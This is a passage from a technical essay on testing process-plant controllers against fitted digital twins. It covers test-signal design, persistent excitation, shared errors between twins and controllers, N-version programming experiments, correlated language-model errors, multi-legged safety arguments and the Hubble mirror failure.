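The engineer knows every $d(k)$ because the computer generated it. The valve's strength $b$ now has its own term, so the engineer can estimate it from the level's response to $d$. The old controller keeps running throughout.

Let the noise $e$ have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre and the added signal a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. After 2,500 samples, the standard error of $b$, which is the typical size of the error in its estimate, is

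$$\frac{1}{0.2 \times \sqrt{2500}} = \frac{1}{0.2 \times 50} = 0.1$$

The true value is 0.5. The weak-valve twin's value of 0.1 is four standard errors below that, and the reversed-valve twin's value of −0.244 is more than seven below, so the test would almost certainly rule out both twins. The test takes about 42 hours.

The operators would hardly notice the test. Without the added signal, the variance of the level is $1/(1-0.5^2) = 1.333$. With it, the variance is $(1 + 0.5^2 \times 0.2^2)/(1-0.5^2) = 1.347$, or 1% more. Doubling the signal would give the same accuracy from 625 samples, in about ten hours, but would raise the variance by 4% instead of 1%.

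### Randomising against unrecorded causes

Random moves would also correct the bias in the batch reactor's records, which arose because the operators fed fast only when the material smelled pure. If a coin flip sets the feed rate instead, about half the fast batches will contain contaminated material, and their average peak temperature will approach the true 105 °C. This works even if the engineer doesn't know that contamination exists, because the coin flip doesn't depend on it.

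The same example shows that such a test can be dangerous. If coin flips select four batches to run fast, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them is contaminated and reaches 120 °C, 10 degrees over the limit. A careful engineer would instead randomise between the usual feed rate and a slightly faster one.

Operators can also spoil the experiment if they cancel fast feeding whenever the material smells wrong, because the batches that actually run fast are then all pure again. To keep the comparison fair, the engineer has to group the batches by the feed rate the coin flip assigned, including the cancelled ones. This measures the effect of the instruction to feed fast, which is weaker than the effect of fast feeding itself.

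BCOOLER's deliberate exploration in the chiller plants served a similar purpose. The University of Waterloo course slides *Data center cooling using model predictive control* summarise a related 2018 study by Lazic and co-workers, in which a few hours of exploration produced a linear model good enough to regulate temperatures and airflows in a large commercial data centre. The resulting controller was more cost-effective than controllers based on data without exploration.

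### How much variation is enough

Some added signals reveal less than others. Suppose engineers switch off a controller and move the valve by hand, and part of the water takes an extra minute to arrive. The model then needs one coefficient for the present valve move and another for the previous one. If the engineers alternate between +0.2 and −0.2, the previous move is always the opposite of the present one, so they can estimate the difference between the two coefficients but not either one separately.

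Control engineers call a signal persistently exciting if it avoids such patterns. Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems*, give the usual condition. A signal $d$ is persistently exciting of order $n$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_t D_t^\top\big] \succ 0, \qquad D_t = \begin{bmatrix} d_{t-1} & d_{t-2} & \cdots & d_{t-n} \end{bmatrix}^\top$$

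The symbol $\succ 0$ means that the matrix is positive definite. In plain terms, no weighted sum of $n$ successive values is always zero, unless all the weights are zero. For $n = 2$, the alternating signal and an independent random signal of the same size give

$$0.04\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.04\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Neighbouring values of the alternating signal always add up to zero, so the matrix on the left has determinant zero and the signal is persistently exciting only of order 1. The random signal is persistently exciting of every order. Models with more coefficients generally need an input signal of higher order.

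What matters in the end is whether the plant itself moves enough, and this depends on the plant as well as the signal. Borghesi, Baroncini and colleagues (2025), in *On Sufficient Richness for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, therefore separate two ideas that engineers often merge. They call an input sufficiently rich for a plant if it makes the signals used for fitting, such as the states and control moves, persistently exciting. If $w_t$ is the vector of those signals, there must be a window length $T$ and a positive number $\alpha$ such that

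$$\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+T} w_\tau w_\tau^\top \succeq \alpha I \quad\text{for every } t$$

Every window of that length must contain movement in all directions, so a single burst of testing followed by years of steady operation does not qualify.

Borghesi and colleagues consider a stable linear plant with one input and $n$ states, all of which the input can influence. They prove that the input is sufficiently rich for the states and moves together if and only if it is persistently exciting of order $n+1$. The tank's difficulty reappears in their proof, since excitation fails when the input follows a fixed feedback rule almost exactly for very long stretches.

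Choosing a test signal is harder for plants with several inputs, because a signal that varies enough for one plant may not vary enough for another of the same size. A stricter condition on the signal works for all of them, but there is little room to relax it. In an example with seven states and three inputs, a signal that fell one step short of that condition failed to excite the plant fully. Engineers who do not yet know the plant therefore have good reason to use more variation than the minimum.

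### Test signals and what they cost

Most industrial tests are simpler than this theory. *AI learns to mimic process dynamics* (Mercangoez, Cortinovis and Dominguez), an article from the automation company ABB, describes current practice as a series of open-loop step tests, one variable at a time. An engineer puts a loop in manual, moves one valve, waits for the plant to settle and goes on to the next.

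Opening the loop can disturb a plant more than the step does. With the controller off, the tank's level has a variance of $1/(1-0.9^2) = 5.26$ even without a step, almost four times the usual 1.33. The level also takes about half an hour to complete 95% of its response to a step. A large column may need many hours for each step. The patent *Automated closed loop step testing of process units* describes project teams that often supervise a unit around the clock so that the steps do not push it past its limits.

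Engineers can shorten the test by using signals that keep changing. A pseudo-random binary signal jumps between two levels in a fixed sequence that looks random. Generalised binary noise also has two levels, but at regular intervals it randomly either switches or stays where it is. Engineers choose how long either signal tends to stay at one level, because a slow plant barely reacts to fast switching.

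However, a signal with only two levels cannot reveal a curve. In the heat exchanger, data from a test that used only hot flows of 50% and 100% of the cold flow would fit the straight line and the physical equation equally well. A multilevel signal that also included 75% would reveal the half-degree difference between them, if the test ran long enough to distinguish it from the noise.

Zhu's *Progress in MPC Identification* compares the old and new methods on a vacuum distillation unit at a European refinery. The unit's first model predictive controller had required about 12 days of round-the-clock step testing. For the new test, the engineers left that controller running and moved six of its eight inputs at once with generalised binary noise, along with some of the setpoints. They fitted models after 20 hours and adjusted the size of some steps. After 48 hours the software graded all the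 expected relationships as good, and the engineers stopped the test at 52 hours.

That is a saving of about 80%, though the figure comes from Zhu, whose company sells the software, and the 12 days may have covered more inputs. The original controller sometimes overreacted, which Zhu attributes to a model that underestimated how strongly the plant responds to some inputs. This is a milder form of the weak-valve error, and it occurred in a model built from a deliberate test. The new model generally had larger responses and included two relationships that the old one had missed. With the new model, the controller behaved more steadily, and the engineers could make it slightly faster.

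Kuntz, Downs and colleagues (2023), in *An industrial case study on the combined identification and offset-free control*, ran a shorter test on a reactor at Eastman Chemical's plant in Kingsport, Tennessee. They changed the existing controller's setpoints and let it move the valves. Three controlled variables, each set high or low, gave eight combinations. The engineers held each combination for about 30 minutes and then let the plant rest for another 30, so the whole test took about eight hours. Beforehand, they checked the changes against historical data to make sure they would not hurt production.

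During the test, the temperature missed two of its setpoints, although the old model had predicted it would reach them. The engineers fitted a new model, then ran the controller with each model on a separate day. The average tracking error, roughly the squared difference between the temperature and its setpoint, was 38% lower with the new model. One day per model is a small sample, and the comparison used the same kind of setpoint changes as the fitting data, but it took place on the real reactor.

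Even with good data, the models needed other checks. One of the new models forecast the measurements well, but when Kuntz and colleagues simulated a step in each input, its predictions moved in ways they considered spurious. They put a smoother version into service.

### Moving several inputs together

Moving inputs independently is usually good advice, but it can fail when two inputs have almost opposite effects. Patwardhan and Gopaluni simulated a high-purity distillation column of this kind in *A Receding Horizon Approach to Input Design for Closed Loop Identification*. Changing one input alone shifts both product purities a lot. When both inputs change together by similar amounts, their effects almost cancel, and a controller needs the small remaining effect to adjust one purity without the other. In an ordinary test with independent moves, the large effect makes the small one hard to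 measure.

The model from the independent test underestimated each of the four input-output responses by 14% to 20%. These errors were enough to reverse the predicted input changes needed to raise the first purity while holding the second steady. The real column requires increases in both inputs, but the model predicts decreases in both. A controller based on this model could therefore move the inputs in the wrong direction and still pass a test on a twin with the same error.

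Patwardhan and Gopaluni got better data by reversing the existing controller's goal. During their test, the predictive controller maximises deviations instead of minimising them, within its usual limits on the inputs and outputs. The controller's model then shows which inputs have to move together to produce a large effect. The test's estimates of the four responses were only 4% to 6% too low, and the directions were correct. The method is appealing for a plant because engineers could switch it on and off in software they already have, though the evidence so far comes from simulation.

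Another option needs no test signal. *MPC closed-loop identification without excitation*, by Zhu, Yan and Zhu, describes switching the weights that a predictive controller gives to its inputs, so that it reacts differently to the same situation at different times. This is similar to running the tank for some weeks with a gain of 1.2 instead of 0.8.

### Designing a test that stays within limits

A test should be informative without disrupting the plant much, but these aims conflict. *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023) advises making test signals as small or as short as the required accuracy permits, because they disturb production and operators have to watch the plant. In optimal experiment design, engineers calculate the trade-off, for example by finding the signal that gives the most accurate model for a given disturbance. The best experiment usually depends on the plant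 properties it is supposed to discover, a circularity that *Adaptive experiment design for LTI systems* (2013) describes as a key problem of the field. An adaptive design therefore starts with a rough model and recalculates the signal as the model improves.

Hu and colleagues take this approach and add a limit on how far the test may move the output. They assume a linear plant under a known controller that keeps it stable. Let $\delta_t$ be the part of the output that is due to the test, meaning the difference from what the output would have been without it. At each step, their method chooses the added signal $d_t$ by solving

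$$\min_{d_t}\ \det P_{t+1} \quad\text{subject to}\quad |d_t| \le d_{\max}, \quad \delta_{\min} \le \delta_{t+1} \le \delta_{\max}$$

$P_{t+1}$ is the estimated covariance matrix of the errors in the model's coefficients. With two coefficients, the square root of its determinant is proportional to the area of the region that probably contains them, so the method shrinks this region as fast as the limits allow. If the plant has a delay, the limit applies to the first output that the move can affect.

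The solution is simple enough to calculate at every sample. The best move is always to push the input as far up or as far down as permitted, and random noise in the plant helps determine the direction. Hu and colleagues prove that the resulting signal is persistently exciting of every order, as long as neither direction ever becomes almost certain.

They also prove when the limits can be kept. In the tank, the effect of the test follows

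$$\delta(k+1) = 0.5\,\delta(k) + 0.5\,d(k)$$

If the effect of the added signal is within its limits now, adding nothing more halves it by the next minute, so the software can always keep it within them. Hu and colleagues call such limits recursively feasible. In plants that overshoot, an effect within its limits now may later exceed them whatever the software does. Their proof gives a number $\nu$, calculated from the plant's response, such that any symmetric limit of at least $\nu\,d_{\max}$ is recursively feasible, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest added signal. In one of their simulated systems, $\nu$ was about 5.14 and $d_{\max}$ was 0.05, so limits of 0.26 or more were guaranteed to be recursively feasible.

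The comparison between the designed signal and a pseudo-random binary signal used 100 simulated runs, with a setpoint of 1 and a largest added signal of 0.3. The binary signal often moved the output by more than 25% of the setpoint, while with the designed signal the output soon settled within limits such as 12%. Tighter limits made the model converge more slowly, but with looser limits it became about as accurate as with the binary signal. Without any added signal, the model improved very slowly, if at all.

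A second system, with an added delay, met the conditions for identification even without a test, but allowing the output to move by 2% of the setpoint made the estimates converge much faster. For an engineer with only a week available, the speed of convergence matters more than whether unlimited data would eventually be enough.

The guarantee is less reliable at the start of a test. It holds for the true plant, but the software calculates the effect of each move from its current model. In the simulations, the output exceeded the limits early on, when the model was still poor, and the tighter limit led to larger violations. For example, suppose the tank's limit is 0.2 centimetres and the software starts from the weak-valve twin. It would permit a steady push of 1 point, which moves the real level by 1 centimetre, five times the limit. Engineers can begin with a much smaller signal and increase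 it as the estimates settle.

The limit also applies only to movement that the test causes. If the level is already close to an alarm limit, an ordinary disturbance plus a permitted test move can trigger the alarm.

### What a safe test leaves unknown

From a small signal, engineers learn only how the plant responds near its present state. In the tank test, the added moves were typically 0.2 points, whereas the controller with a gain of 5.8 might move the valve by 58 points. To apply the measured $b$ to a move nearly 300 times as large, the engineer has to assume that the tank responds in proportion over the whole range, but real valves often don't. Similarly, more small tests within the heat exchanger's recorded range would not have corrected the straight-line twin's error at higher flows.

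Larger test signals widen the range of the data, but only up to the plant's limits. At the Hangzhou mill, the motor current sometimes came close to the trip point, so a badly timed test signal could have stopped production. Nobody will heat a reactor towards a runaway reaction to check the twin's forecast. A fitted twin's forecasts of the most dangerous states will therefore remain extrapolations, however well engineers design the test. For those states, engineers need physical laws, experiments on small equipment, or protection that works whatever the controller does.

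Some plants cannot be tested usefully even in normal operation. *Step-Test Free Apc Implementation Using Dynamic Simulation* describes a column at the Scanraff refinery in Sweden that separates propylene from propane, where step tests were not feasible. The engineers developed a workable control strategy on a dynamic simulation instead. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Distillation Model-Predictive Control Projects* reports four projects that replaced step tests with first-principles simulation, because tests are expensive and risk breaching equipment, safety and environmental limits. These projects avoided the risks of testing but relied on the equations and parameters in their simulations.

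Test results also go out of date as the plant changes. Mercangoez and colleagues point out that catalysts lose activity, compressors foul and heat exchangers clog. Control Global's *Quicker plant testing and modeling* (2007) describes a crude-oil unit at Tesoro's refinery in Mandan, North Dakota, whose predictive controller went into service in 2001 and ran for about a year before changes in the distillation section left it out of date. A controller's approval based on a twin should therefore have an expiry date, or engineers should repeat a small test from time to time.

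If engineers refit both the twin and the controller with all of the new data, they no longer have an independent test. Suppose the 2,500 samples from the tank give an estimate of 0.4 for $b$, one standard error too low. The refitted twin then has $a = 0.82$, and the gain that removes a deviation there in one step is 2.05. A test on the twin shows perfect control, just as it did for the gain of 5.8 on the weak-valve twin. But on the plant, the factor is now $0.9 - 0.5 \times 2.05 = -0.125$, which is nearly as good. The test is no more independent than before, but the controller works because the error it shares with the twin is now small.

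To check this, the engineers could fit the controller to half of the samples and the test twin to the other half. Each half would give an estimate of $b$ with a standard error of 0.14, so a large error in one would probably make the two estimates disagree. The split would not expose errors common to both halves, such as those caused by a valve that responds differently to large moves or by a test run entirely in winter.

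### Controllers that need less than a full model

In *Data informativity*, van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019) argue that some control tasks do not require determining the plant's properties uniquely, which has been the aim so far. They consider the set of all plants that could have produced the data. If one controller works on every plant in the set, it works on the real one, so engineers do not need to know which plant that is.

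Their condition for stabilisation applies to noise-free linear plants with measured states. Write the recorded states as the columns of a matrix $X_-$, the control moves made in those states as $U_-$, and the states that followed as $X_+$. The data are sufficient to find a stabilising rule $u = Kx$ if and only if $X_-$ has full row rank and there is a matrix $X_-^\dagger$ with

$$X_-X_-^\dagger = I \qquad\text{and}\qquad X_+X_-^\dagger \text{ stable}$$

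A matrix is stable if applying it repeatedly shrinks every state towards zero. The controller is then $K = U_-X_-^\dagger$. It works because $X_+X_-^\dagger$ equals the closed-loop matrix $A + BK$ for every plant that fits the data, even though $A$ and $B$ may differ from plant to plant.

van Waarde and colleagues illustrate this with an unstable plant that has two states and one input. After only two control moves, infinitely many plants fit the data, with two coefficients free to take any value. Yet the rule $u = -x_1 - 0.5\,x_2$ stabilises all of them. An engineer who insisted on identifying the plant first would have had to collect more data.

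The tank's routine records also meet the condition, but to little effect. Since every move was −0.8 times the level, $U_-X_-^\dagger$ is always −0.8, and the only controller the data can guarantee is the old one. The reason is easy to check. Every model that fits the records multiplies a deviation by

$$0.5 + (0.8 - K)\,b'$$

each minute, where $b'$ can be any number. For any gain $K$ other than 0.8, some value of $b'$ makes this larger than 1.

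A larger plant offers more choice, but a similar restriction applies. The theorem's guarantee covers only controllers whose state-move pairs are weighted sums of recorded pairs. This precise form of staying within coverage lets engineers combine recorded responses in new ways, but not try kinds of moves missing from the records.

The approach also lets engineers test a controller better, by requiring it to pass on every model that the data still allow rather than on just one fitted twin. The table applies this rule to the tank, assuming that the estimate of $b$ is exactly 0.5 and treating values within two standard errors of it as possible.

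| Data | Possible values of $b$ | Gains that are stable on every possible model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine records only | Any | 0.8 |
| 2,500 samples with the random signal | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.09 to 2.9 |
| 10,000 samples with the random signal | 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.03 to 3.3 |
| Exact knowledge of the tank | 0.5 | −0.2 to 3.8 |

Two days of barely noticeable testing would expand the approved gains from a single value to a wide range, and the gain of 5.8 would fail. Extending the tests to a full week would add much less.

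The result matters less for a typical learned controller. Training usually aims to maximise reward, and the closest task in the paper is linear quadratic regulation, which penalises deviations and control effort over time. For that task, van Waarde and colleagues find that the data must be essentially as informative as for full identification. They also assume linear dynamics and noise-free data, which are strong assumptions for a process plant.

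Stability is also a weaker requirement than safety. A gain of 3.6 is stable on the real tank because it multiplies the error in the level by −0.9 each minute, but a level that starts 10 centimetres too high will be 9 centimetres too low a minute later. If the pump below the tank runs dry when the level is 8 centimetres too low, this provably stable controller will breach the plant's limit.

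## How much a pass on the twin should count

Some plants will have little evidence beyond a pass on a fitted twin. They may have no good physical model, no sister plant and no permission to disturb production. Engineers can still calculate how far the pass should lower their estimate of the risk.

Suppose that before the test, the testers think there is a 20% chance that the controller is unsafe, meaning that it would breach a limit on the plant. Suppose also that a safe controller always passes, and that an unsafe one has a 10% chance of passing an independent test, perhaps because the dangerous situation doesn't come up during the run. Out of 1,000 such controllers, all 800 safe ones would pass, and so would 20 of the 200 unsafe ones. So 20 of the 820 that pass would be unsafe, and a pass lowers the chance that the controller is unsafe from 20% to about 2.4%.

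Now suppose there is an 80% chance that the twin shares the error that makes the controller unsafe, so that the controller passes there. Of the 200 unsafe controllers, 160 pass for this reason, and four of the other 40 pass by luck. Unsafe controllers then account for 164 of the 964 passes, so a controller that passes has a 17.0% chance of being unsafe. Further runs with new disturbances would eventually catch those four but none of the 160, so unlimited testing on the twin cannot bring the risk below 160 in 960, or 16.7%.

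In general, let $p$ be the risk before the test, $c$ the chance of a shared error, and $\beta$ the chance that an unsafe controller passes one run when the twin does not share its error. After $n$ passes, if the runs are otherwise independent,

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid n\text{ passes})=\frac{p\,[\,c+(1-c)\,\beta^{n}\,]}{p\,[\,c+(1-c)\,\beta^{n}\,]+1-p}$$

More runs shrink $\beta^n$ towards zero but leave $c$ as it was.

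| Chance of a shared error | Risk after one pass | Risk after unlimited passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| 80% | 17.0% | 16.7% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

Lowering the chance of a shared error from 80% to 50% strengthens the evidence from a pass more than any number of extra runs. The right row of the table also depends on whether the controller stays within the conditions the data cover. Within them, engineers can measure the twin's accuracy and might justify 10%. Outside them, a controller trained and tested in the same twin belongs near the bottom of the table.

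### Estimating the chance of a shared error

The 80% is a judgement, and plant records alone cannot supply the true figure. Simethy and colleagues' wastewater study offers a rough comparison. Their twin approved 15 of 17 unsafe plans in one set, or 88%. If an independent test would have passed 10% of those plans, the chance of a shared error was about 87%. But with only 17 plans, a 95% confidence interval for the 88% runs from about 64% to 99%, which puts the chance of a shared error between 60% and 98%. The result also comes from only one twin of one process.

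Engineers could estimate, rather than guess, how often a twin passes unsafe controllers by rehearsing the whole procedure for their own plant. They would run a rough first-principles model, as a stand-in for the plant, under a copy of the old controller to produce artificial records, then fit a twin to those records. Next they would train several controllers and count how many of those that are unsafe on the stand-in pass on the twin. Repeating this with different parameters in the stand-in would give a range of estimates. The rehearsal can't include mechanisms that the stand-in lacks.

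Engineers can also use real data to check whether the twin and the controller's own model share errors. They leave an unusual episode, such as a start-up, out of the records, fit both models to the rest, and compare their errors on that episode. If both forecast too low a temperature at the same moments, they probably share errors elsewhere too. However, the plant came through that episode, so the episode may be milder than the situations that matter most.

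### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same question decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. Some engineers also proposed running two versions on the same tests and accepting any output on which both agreed. Both methods depend on separate teams making unrelated mistakes.

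Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from one specification and agreed not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 random cases before the main experiment, in which all 27 ran on the same million random cases. A separately written reference program supplied the right answers.

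Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the million cases. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, about 127 such cases would be expected. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

The programs came from two universities, but every common fault in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case, though nothing in the specification had misled them. Knight and Leveson acknowledge that a fault common to all 27 programs and the reference program would have gone unnoticed, though they thought this very unlikely. An unnoticed shared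 fault is the main worry in arrangement A, where the controller is trained on the twin and then judged against it.

They limit their conclusion to this one problem, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Of 69 attempts to generate a program, 48 produced one that passed the 200 entry tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of the million main tests, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the faulty programs checked whether three points fit inside a given circle by drawing the circle through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

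### Why separate work does not give independent errors

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen without any contact between the programmers. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on case $x$, which is a measure of how difficult the case is. Two programs chosen separately both fail on that case with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all cases, this gives

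$$P(\text{both fail})=\mathbb{E}\big[\theta(X)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}\big(\theta(X)\big)$$

The squared mean is the answer under independence. The variance is extra, and it disappears only if all cases are equally difficult.

Suppose two programs each fail with probability 0.1 on the same difficult tenth of cases, independently of each other, and never on the rest. Each program's overall failure rate is 0.01, and the rate at which both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. This is ten times the 0.0001 we would expect if their failures were independent across all cases. If one program fails, the case must be difficult, so the chance that the other fails rises from 1% to 10%.

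The same reasoning applies to models fitted to plant records, where the difficult cases are the situations the records don't cover. If such models are wrong 80% of the time in those situations and never elsewhere, then whenever one is wrong, another has an 80% chance of being wrong too, however small the gaps in the records are. This 80% is not quite the $c$ of the earlier calculation, because a false-safe approval also requires the twin to err towards safety. For example, the tank's reversed-valve twin was badly wrong about the valve but still rejected the controller with a gain of 5.8.

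Eckhardt and Lee's model also helps in deciding how to combine several twins. Suppose that each of three twins has an 80% chance of missing a particular danger, and that their errors there are otherwise unrelated. A majority vote among them would miss it 90% of the time, which is worse than using one twin. If a failure on any of the three blocks approval, the danger gets through only 51% of the time, but this rule also rejects more safe controllers. If each twin wrongly fails 5% of safe controllers, the three together fail 14%.

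Building the twins by different methods can help further. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to programs developed by different methods and concludes that using different methods makes simultaneous failure less likely. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance between how difficult the cases are for one method and how difficult they are for the other. For example, if a fitted network and a physical simulator each fail on a tenth of the cases, but on different tenths, they never fail together.

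### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors in learned models on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They looked at how often two language models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong.

| Collection of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
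|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues had some models judge others' answers, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked an answer right whenever they would have made the same mistake.

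These percentages do not carry over to plant models. Two language models can easily make the same error on a question with only three wrong options, whereas a twin forecasts continuous quantities. Some of the agreement may also come from misleading or wrongly marked questions. Two twins fitted to one historian share all their training data, while language models share much but not all of theirs, so the twins' errors might match more often. But the twins' forecasts for untried moves may differ just because they started from different random values.

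The finding about accuracy is more useful to a plant engineer, because a team that picks its second twin for fitting the records as well as the first may be picking one that makes the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a way to check. For each pair of models, it compares their matching wrong answers with a baseline from all the other models on the same questions. This separates similarity specific to the pair from questions that mislead nearly every model. With a dozen candidate twins, engineers could do the same for forecasts of left-out episodes.

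Shared errors limit the benefit of combining models but need not remove it. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) took majority votes among AI-written programs for 224 problems. Voting gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all the programs. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 and the highest from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed the worst program's isolated mistakes, but not the 419 cases on which many programs failed together.

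### Combining a twin test with other evidence

Most approvals rest on more than one kind of evidence. Safety engineers use the term "two-legged" for an argument with two separate lines of support. Littlewood and Wright (2007) calculated how much confidence a second leg adds in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. Their example is software that should fail less than once in 1,000 uses. One leg is a long series of tests without a failure, which depends on having a correct way to judge each output, called an oracle. The other is a proof that the software meets its specification, which supports the claim only if the specification is right. A misunderstanding about what the software should do could make both the oracle and the specification wrong.

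Under one set of assumptions, either leg of the argument alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim. Using both reduces the doubt to 4.5%, so the second leg is well worth having. Multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4%, which makes the second leg look much stronger than it is.

Another of their examples isolates the effect of the shared assumption. The specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, the proof is otherwise infallible, and the software has passed 4,602 tests. If the oracle is still right whenever the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt is 0.022%. If the two are always wrong together, the same test results leave a doubt of 9.8%, more than 400 times as large.

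A good off-policy evaluation adds less to a pass on a fitted twin than a short closed-loop trial does, because the evaluation and the twin both need the records to contain the control moves that matter. The trial could also mislead if the weather was mild or the raw material unusually pure, but a twin's mistake about a valve doesn't make either of those conditions more likely.

Littlewood and Wright also found that good results can reduce confidence. In one example, 17,921 tests without a failure lower confidence in the software from 99.6% to 66.8%. A run that long could mean that the software is excellent or that the oracle cannot detect failures, and the chance that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%. They found this example by a numerical search and left open whether real experts would hold such beliefs.

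A twin can raise the same suspicion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it passes everything, as it might if it ignored the control moves, and that otherwise it works like the independent test at the start of this section. If one controller passes, its risk falls from 20% to 4.5%. If the team then tries 20 unrelated designs and all pass, the chance that the twin passes everything rises to 85%, and each design's risk is back up to 17%. Engineers can guard against this by running deliberately bad controllers on the twin, such as one with a reversed valve signal. A twin that fails them at least responds to the control moves, though it may still be wrong about subtler faults outside coverage.

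### When agreement among models is evidence

Climate scientists cannot run their tests in advance either, so they often ask whether many models give the same forecast. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker asked when such agreement would have special significance. One case is when the models all agree and at least one of them is very probably right on the question, which makes the shared answer probably right too. Scientists might infer that a set includes such a model from how they put the set together or from its past performance. Parker concluded that the arguments she considered do not show that agreement makes interesting claims about the future climate likely to be true.

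After the random-signal test on the tank, the models that the data still allow almost certainly include one that closely matches the plant, so if a controller is stable on all of them, that is evidence that it will be stable on the plant. The models in the ensemble fitted by gradient descent to routine records also agreed closely with each other, but none closely matched the plant, and adding more of the same kind would not have changed that.

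Engineers should therefore choose twins that cover the range of possibilities the data allow, instead of collecting those that fit best. The philosopher Dethier, who also studies climate models, attributes the problem to relying on agreement between models, not to the models themselves, and expects other ways of using them to be more informative. For a plant, engineers could look for situations in which twins that fit the records equally well give different predictions.

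### The Hubble mirror

The Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror passed its acceptance test even though it was the wrong shape. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traces the error to a device called a reflective null corrector, made of two small mirrors and a lens. Technicians at the manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, bounced light off the telescope's 2.4-metre mirror through this device, polished away any errors that appeared, and measured again. The lens was 1.3 millimetres out of position, so they polished the mirror precisely into the wrong shape, with an error ten times the permitted size.

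Perkin-Elmer then used the same device to verify the finished mirror. This was an example of arrangement A, because the same error affected both the making of the mirror and the test.

Two other instruments revealed the problem before launch. One, designed to imitate the reflection from a perfect mirror, clearly showed the error in the null corrector. The other, a second null corrector made only of lenses, showed the error in the mirror. The people who saw these results assumed that these two instruments were at fault. The investigators found that Perkin-Elmer's design scientists and NASA's managers did not know about the conflicting data, and that worries about cost and schedule had discouraged independent tests. NASA had accepted a plan that relied on a single device, and Perkin-Elmer had considered and rejected some simple tests that would have guarded against a large error.

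A simple independent test can reduce the risk more than a precise dependent one. In the calculation at the start of this section, an independent test that misses half of all unsafe controllers would lower the risk from 20% to 11.1%, while unlimited runs on the twin would lower it only to 16.7%. At a plant, the simple test might be an hour's calculation with a heat balance, or an experienced operator's estimate of how far the level should move. If it contradicts the twin, engineers should find out which is wrong before they approve anything. They will be tempted to blame the simple test, especially when the twin is elaborate and has matched the records for months.

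### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

In practice, a twin fails some safe controllers, so a failure doesn't prove that a controller is unsafe. So far we have assumed that every safe controller passes. Suppose instead that the twin fails 5% of them, with the other figures unchanged.

| Result | Risk after an independent test | Risk after a test on the fitted twin |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 20% |
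| Pass | 2.6% | 17.7% |
| Failure | 82% | 47% |

A pass on the fitted twin barely changes the estimated risk, while a failure more than doubles it. An error shared by the controller and the twin can hide a danger, but it cannot explain why the twin predicts one. A failure is therefore a reason to stop and investigate, even in conditions the data doesn't cover, where the false alarm rate may well be above 5%.

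If the twin forecasts that a tank will overflow 40 minutes after a pump trips, an engineer can check the pump's flow, the tank's volume and the valve's closing time, and may find a programming error or a real fault in the controller. A failure is therefore more valuable than a pass, which gives engineers nothing specific to check. If they respond to a failure by adjusting the twin until the controller passes, they lose what the failure could have shown them.

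### What weak evidence is good for

A pass on the twin is weak evidence, but a run costs almost nothing and the result is enough for some decisions. Suppose a controller would save €90,000 and a breach would cost €500,000. Installing the controller is worthwhile if the risk of a breach is below 18%, so a pass that lowers the risk from 20% to 17% would justify installing it. If a breach would cost €5 million, the risk would have to be below 1.8%, and no number of passes on this twin could lower it that far.

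Ranking controllers is a more promising use of the twin. Engineers with ten candidate controllers and time for one trial have to choose one, and Zhang, Paine and colleagues found that learned models often rank controllers well when the data are varied. The winner's score will be too high, as in the example of the 100 equally good settings, but if the candidates differ, the winner will tend to be better than average. The engineers should confirm that the ranking beats a random choice, because Qin and colleagues' evaluation from narrow records did not.

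Twins can also help engineers choose what to test on the plant. The tank's two wrong twins give similar predictions for routine operation but different ones for a change of setpoint, so changing the setpoint on the real tank is an easy and informative experiment. A run can be useful in this way even when the controller passes on every twin. If the new controller moves a valve much further than the old one would have, the engineers know they have to measure the plant's response to larger valve movements, and they can increase the movement in small steps.

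### What an honest test report would state

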